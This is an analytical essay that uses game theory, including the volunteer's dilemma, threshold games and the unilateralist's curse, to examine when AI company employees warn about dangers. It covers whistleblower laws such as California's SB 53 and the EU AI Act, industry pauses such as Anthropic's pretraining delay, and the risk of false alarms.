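Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, notes that a company could violate its own safety policy and clearly create a risk without breaking any law. An employee who reports this may have no protection.

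California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. An employee only has to reasonably believe there is a danger, and AIWI also lists a shifted burden of proof and access to court injunctions among the law's strengths. The burden of proof matters because almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues say of the executive OpenAI fired in January. But they also note that the law protects disclosures about safety only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

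The law also leaves out most employees. It covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way.

In the volunteer's dilemma, narrow protection can work better than broad protection. Suppose that only two of the ten employees are eligible for protection, that it halves their cost ratio to 0.125, and that everyone knows who they are. The other eight can leave the warning to these two, and the chance that neither gives it is only 1.6%, compared with a 10% chance that nobody does when all ten are protected. The advantage disappears if the two don't know about the danger, or if the other eight wrongly assume that they do. This is a serious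 weakness in a company where managers can restrict what the safety team sees.

Congress has been considering wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. The Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable, bar forced arbitration of disputes, and give employees who suffer retaliation legal costs and double back pay. The version in the defence bill would also cover contractors.

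Back pay compensates for lost wages, but much of an AI researcher's K may come from other losses. A warning that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the equity the employee keeps. Future employers can quietly decline to hire a known whistleblower. Back pay also comes only after a legal fight, so a risk-averse employee will value it at less than the full amount.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain to the authorities about breaches and builds on an existing directive that protects whistleblowers. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025, and the directive's protection against retaliation was due to cover them from August 2026. Anonymity reduces K before anyone has to go to court, though an employee who is one of ten people with access to the evidence may not stay anonymous for long. The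 channel is for suspected breaches of the Act, so it is less useful for dangers the Act doesn't cover.

### Making the warning somebody's job

The law can also require warnings, so that nobody has to volunteer. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A company risks a penalty if it stays silent, and if it reports, it can tell its investors that the law required it to.

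In Ding's model, making the reports public has a drawback. In the numerical example, a rival that saw every dangerous finding would estimate a 50% chance that each one came from an advanced laboratory. The rival speeds up when its estimate is above 40%, so it would speed up every time. But defenders would learn of every danger, instead of the small fraction that companies choose to publish. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts the rival to speed up. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which should help keep them from competitors.

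A duty to report still relies on the company noticing the incident and admitting that it must be reported. Outside evaluators can look for themselves, and in September 2026 California passed two further laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that commits participating companies to external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Reporting a danger is part of an auditor's job, so a warning no longer depends on one employee risking a career. But an auditor whose client can replace it may lose that client by warning.

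These state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without enacting its own protections, employees in California would again bear more of the cost of a warning.

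## When one warning is not enough or may be wrong

Even if the law makes it safer to speak, a regulator may ignore a lone employee, and the employee may be mistaken. The basic game leaves out both possibilities. In the dark street example, one call brings the engineer, and every household can see that its lights are off. But a warning about AI may need support from several people before anyone acts on it, and the people who could give it may disagree about whether there is any danger.

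### When several people must speak

Suppose a regulator will investigate only if at least k employees report the same danger. This is a threshold game, and the volunteer's dilemma is the case where k is 1. Everyone who reports pays K, whether or not enough others do. A report changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the others report too. With fewer, the regulator still does nothing, and with more, it would have investigated anyway. If each of n employees reports with probability p, they are willing to randomise only if

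C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k) = K/U

The left-hand side is the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 employees report, and C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose those k − 1 employees. When k is 1, the left-hand side is the chance that none of the others report, as in the one-volunteer equilibrium.

Take three employees, two of whom must report, with a cost ratio of 0.25. Each has two colleagues, and a report matters if exactly one of them also reports:

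2p(1 − p) = 0.25

This has two solutions, reporting rates of about 0.15 and 0.85. Enough people report in 94% of cases at the higher rate, but in only 6% at the lower rate.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which nobody reports, although universal silence is never an equilibrium when one volunteer is enough. An employee who expects both colleagues to keep quiet has no reason to report, because a single report would incur K and have no effect. Yet all three would be better off if two of them reported.

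The lower solution is a tipping point. If employees think each colleague will report with a probability below 15%, reporting isn't worthwhile, and they gradually stop doing it. If they think the probability is between 15% and 85%, reporting is worthwhile and becomes more common. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, describe the same trap in evolving populations, which never gain volunteers if they start with none.

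The next table applies the condition to ten employees with a cost ratio of 0.25. It shows the equilibrium with the most reporting, which is also the best for the employees.

| Reports needed | Each reports | Too few report | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% | None |
| 2 | 23% | 28% | 4% |
| 3 | 32% | 34% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 38% | 27% |

Each employee reports more often when more reports are needed. This doesn't fully offset the higher threshold in a group of ten, but it more than offsets it in the group of three, where requiring two reports instead of one cuts the chance of failure from 12.5% to 6% because each employee can rely less on the others. That benefit is lost if the group settles into a pattern where no one reports.

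Nöldeke and Peña prove that when more than one volunteer is needed, larger groups succeed less often, even in the best symmetric equilibrium. If the cost of volunteering is high enough, silence is the only symmetric equilibrium in groups above a certain size. When six volunteers are needed and the cost ratio is 0.2, this happens in groups of more than 22.

They also discuss a version in which contributors get a refund if too few people contribute. The organisers of an open letter can offer something similar by promising to publish it only once enough people have signed. Signers then face no consequences unless the letter goes out, so even a slight hope that others will sign is a reason to sign, and the tipping point disappears. If the letter needs signatures from four of the ten employees, each signs with probability 45%, and the chance of getting too few signatures drops from 38% to 27%.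 The employees must trust the organisers to keep an unpublished list secret.

Chen and colleagues propose a reward that the volunteers share. A lone volunteer would collect all of it, so it only has to exceed one person's cost of volunteering to make somebody act when nobody else will. But a reward that small may attract fewer than the k volunteers needed.

### Whether AI warnings need more voices

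If the public needed to hear from several credible insiders that AI is dangerous, it already has. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind and the chief science officer of Anthropic.

More signatures from the same companies would add little, because the signatories share much of their evidence and, critics say, an interest in making their products sound powerful. Axios took the September 2026 warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Test results that outsiders could repeat might have made the warnings possible to check.

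The number of people needed therefore depends on the evidence they have. One employee with documents may be enough to start an investigation into a specific danger when ten without them might not be. When the warnings are broad ones about the direction of AI, governments are more likely to hold back because of what they would lose by acting than because too few people are telling them to act.

### Warning and restraint

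A warning is information, so once one party has given it, everyone can use it. But if one developer slows down, the others can carry on, and the danger may come from one of them. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this point, saying that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" AI progress.

Suppose a pause makes the world safer only if all five developers join it. One developer's pause then matters only if the other four also pause. With a cost ratio of 0.25, there is another tipping point at p⁴ = 0.25, so p is about 0.71. A developer should pause if it thinks each of the others is more than 71% likely to pause, and should continue otherwise. Everyone pausing and nobody pausing are both equilibria. Economists call this an assurance problem.

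In the volunteer's dilemma, expecting others to act is a reason not to act, but a developer that expects its rivals to pause has a reason to pause too. Public promises, and ways of checking them, are therefore much more useful for getting developers to pause than for getting someone to give a warning.

Even this may be too optimistic, because a developer might gain more from racing ahead of paused rivals than from a safe pause by everyone. It would then do best to continue whatever the others do. The developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and a pause would need enforcement as well as trust.

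In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

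Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation that Kokotajlo runs, modelled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues, so the small figure doesn't only reflect how fast rivals would catch up.

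Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If developers kept to this wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little while they waited, because the previous model is only slightly worse.

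Amodei argues that one company can also influence the others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those employers then become much more interested in them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is plausible for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much, but a rival that copied a six-week delay would also lose six weeks of progress.

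Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far restraint should go. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China will last, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

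In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer never makes the others worse off, but a company that pauses alone could. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if another does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake. It would be a better bet if the others became more likely to stop as a result, and Lifland is more hopeful than Amodei that they would.

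A costly delay can also serve as a warning, and it is harder for critics to dismiss as marketing, but outsiders have to know that it was costly. Another reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that, if so, an insider would blow the whistle.

### Why AI may have no fire alarm

The power-cut example assumes that everyone knows there is a problem. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about what happens when they don't. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

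In an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of students who were alone reported the smoke, but nobody did in five of the eight groups of three. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

Strategic waiting cannot easily explain the last result. A student who can see that neither companion will act has nobody to leave the job to, and should respond about as often as a student alone. Pluralistic ignorance explains it much better, since the actors' calm suggests there is no fire. The groups of three also did worse than single students, which the volunteer's dilemma predicts but the laboratory games mostly did not show. Eight groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that larger groups are most likely to fail when nobody is sure there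 is an emergency.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for reacting.

He argues that AGI will never have such a signal, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. AI's successes are also easy to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion, many people concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Some leading scientists said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it,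 but by then a warning would be of little use.

The basic game leaves this problem out because U is the same for everyone and nobody doubts it. Doubt makes a warning worth less to the person giving it. Suppose ten employees have a cost ratio of 0.25, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance the danger is real. Their effective cost ratio is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, and the equilibrium chance that nobody speaks rises from 21% to 59%. If their colleagues' silence then lowers their estimate below 25%, none would speak even if they were the only one who knew.

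Somebody could investigate whether the danger is real, but that takes effort, and one person's findings can inform everyone. Ginzburg treats this investigation as a form of volunteer's dilemma itself. People may therefore wait for someone else to investigate, and then wait again for someone else to report the danger.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2017. Prominent researchers now say openly that AI may soon be able to automate their work, and few people would call them foolish for it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. So a long list of signatories can partly serve as an alarm. But Yudkowsky expected such talk to become acceptable shortly before AGI arrived, and people to keep disagreeing even then.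 People still disagree, and no single event has settled the matter.

One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Developers and governments could similarly agree on what they would do if an AI system passed a particular test. The test would not have to prove that disaster was near, just as an alarm doesn't prove there is a fire, but everyone would have to accept the plan before the result came in.

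### False alarms and the unilateralist's curse

A group can also give a warning when it shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles anyway.

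If each of n parties has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 parties each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen even if all 20 are careful, want what is best for everyone and make estimates that are right on average, because the most optimistic party decides the outcome. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the parallel with auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much.

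The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse both arise because one party's action is enough. In the dilemma, people leave a good action to others, whereas in the curse somebody takes a bad action by mistake. A company where 20 employees see the same ambiguous test result could have either problem. If each employee waits in the hope that someone else will act, a needed warning becomes less likely, but so does a mistaken one.

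Suppose all 20 people recognise the danger if the result shows a real one, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the result dangerous if it is harmless. Anyone who thinks the result shows a danger assumes the others think so too. The table compares what happens if these people always speak up, speak up at about the rate in the larger groups of Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, or speak up at the equilibrium rate for a cost ratio of 0.25.

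| Those who see a danger and speak up | Real danger goes unreported | Harmless result causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 64% |
| 20% | 1% | 18% |
| 7% | 23% | 7% |

The best of these depends on how often ambiguous results are harmless and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one ambiguous result in ten is a real danger, moving from the bottom row to the middle row catches about 2 more real dangers and causes about 10 more false alarms per hundred results. That is worthwhile if missing a real danger does at least five times as much harm as a false alarm.

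For a confidential report to a regulator, the ratio is probably much higher than five, because the regulator can investigate and drop the matter. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability is different because nobody can take them back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb operates and published the mechanism because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They write that it is too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

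Requiring more than one report also protects against false alarms. If each of the 20 employees has an independent 5% chance of wrongly seeing a danger, and reports any danger they see, the chance of at least two mistaken reports is 26%, and of at least three, 8%. A regulator therefore has good reason to wait for corroboration, although waiting may also push employees into the silent equilibrium of the threshold game. Additional reports also provide little corroboration if all the employees relied on the same faulty test.

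Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, follow existing laws or ask what it would mean to be the only person who favours acting. In one version of their model, if only one person can act, that person should do so whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. If four people can act, each should do so only if the estimated net benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

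Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, does nearly as well in their model. Like naming one volunteer in advance, it leaves the choice to a single person. The group then depends on that person's judgment rather than on whichever member is most alarmed.

The curse also affects restraint, because a pause that requires everyone fails if one party continues. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to continue, there is a 41% chance that at least one will make that mistake.

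### What other people's silence means

Bostrom and colleagues raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of America's war in Vietnam, as an awkward case for their own proposal. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so the public would not have seen them if he had followed the majority. *The Progressive* and Ellsberg both acted alone, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that such acts have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true of the past, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government.

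The volunteer's dilemma suggests another reply, which is that people who stay silent may be relieved if someone else gives the warning. Ellsberg's colleagues may have kept quiet because they thought leaking was wrong, or because they feared prison and hoped somebody else would do it. Only the first reason is evidence against leaking, so someone who assumes that every silent colleague opposes a warning may overestimate the opposition.

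Larger groups are therefore likely to give too few warnings when the people who know agree that the danger is real but would suffer heavily for saying so. They are likely to give too many when speaking does the speaker little harm or brings rewards, the evidence is ambiguous, and one person's mistake is hard to undo. An AI company could have both problems at once if its staff publicly exaggerate vague dangers but keep quiet about a specific one because they could lose their jobs for mentioning it.

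A confidential survey might distinguish these cases, which a count of warnings can't. Researchers could ask employees who knew of a concern but didn't report it whether they would have wanted a colleague to report it. If most say yes, they kept quiet because of the burden of reporting or because they were waiting for someone else to do it. If most say no, they thought the warning was wrong.

Investigators could also start from confirmed incidents and find out how many people had known beforehand and said nothing. A new law protecting employees who report dangers offers another test. If the law leads to more reports and most of the additional ones prove correct, there were too few before. If most prove mistaken, there may now be too many, unless the dangers are so severe that catching a few of them justifies many false alarms.
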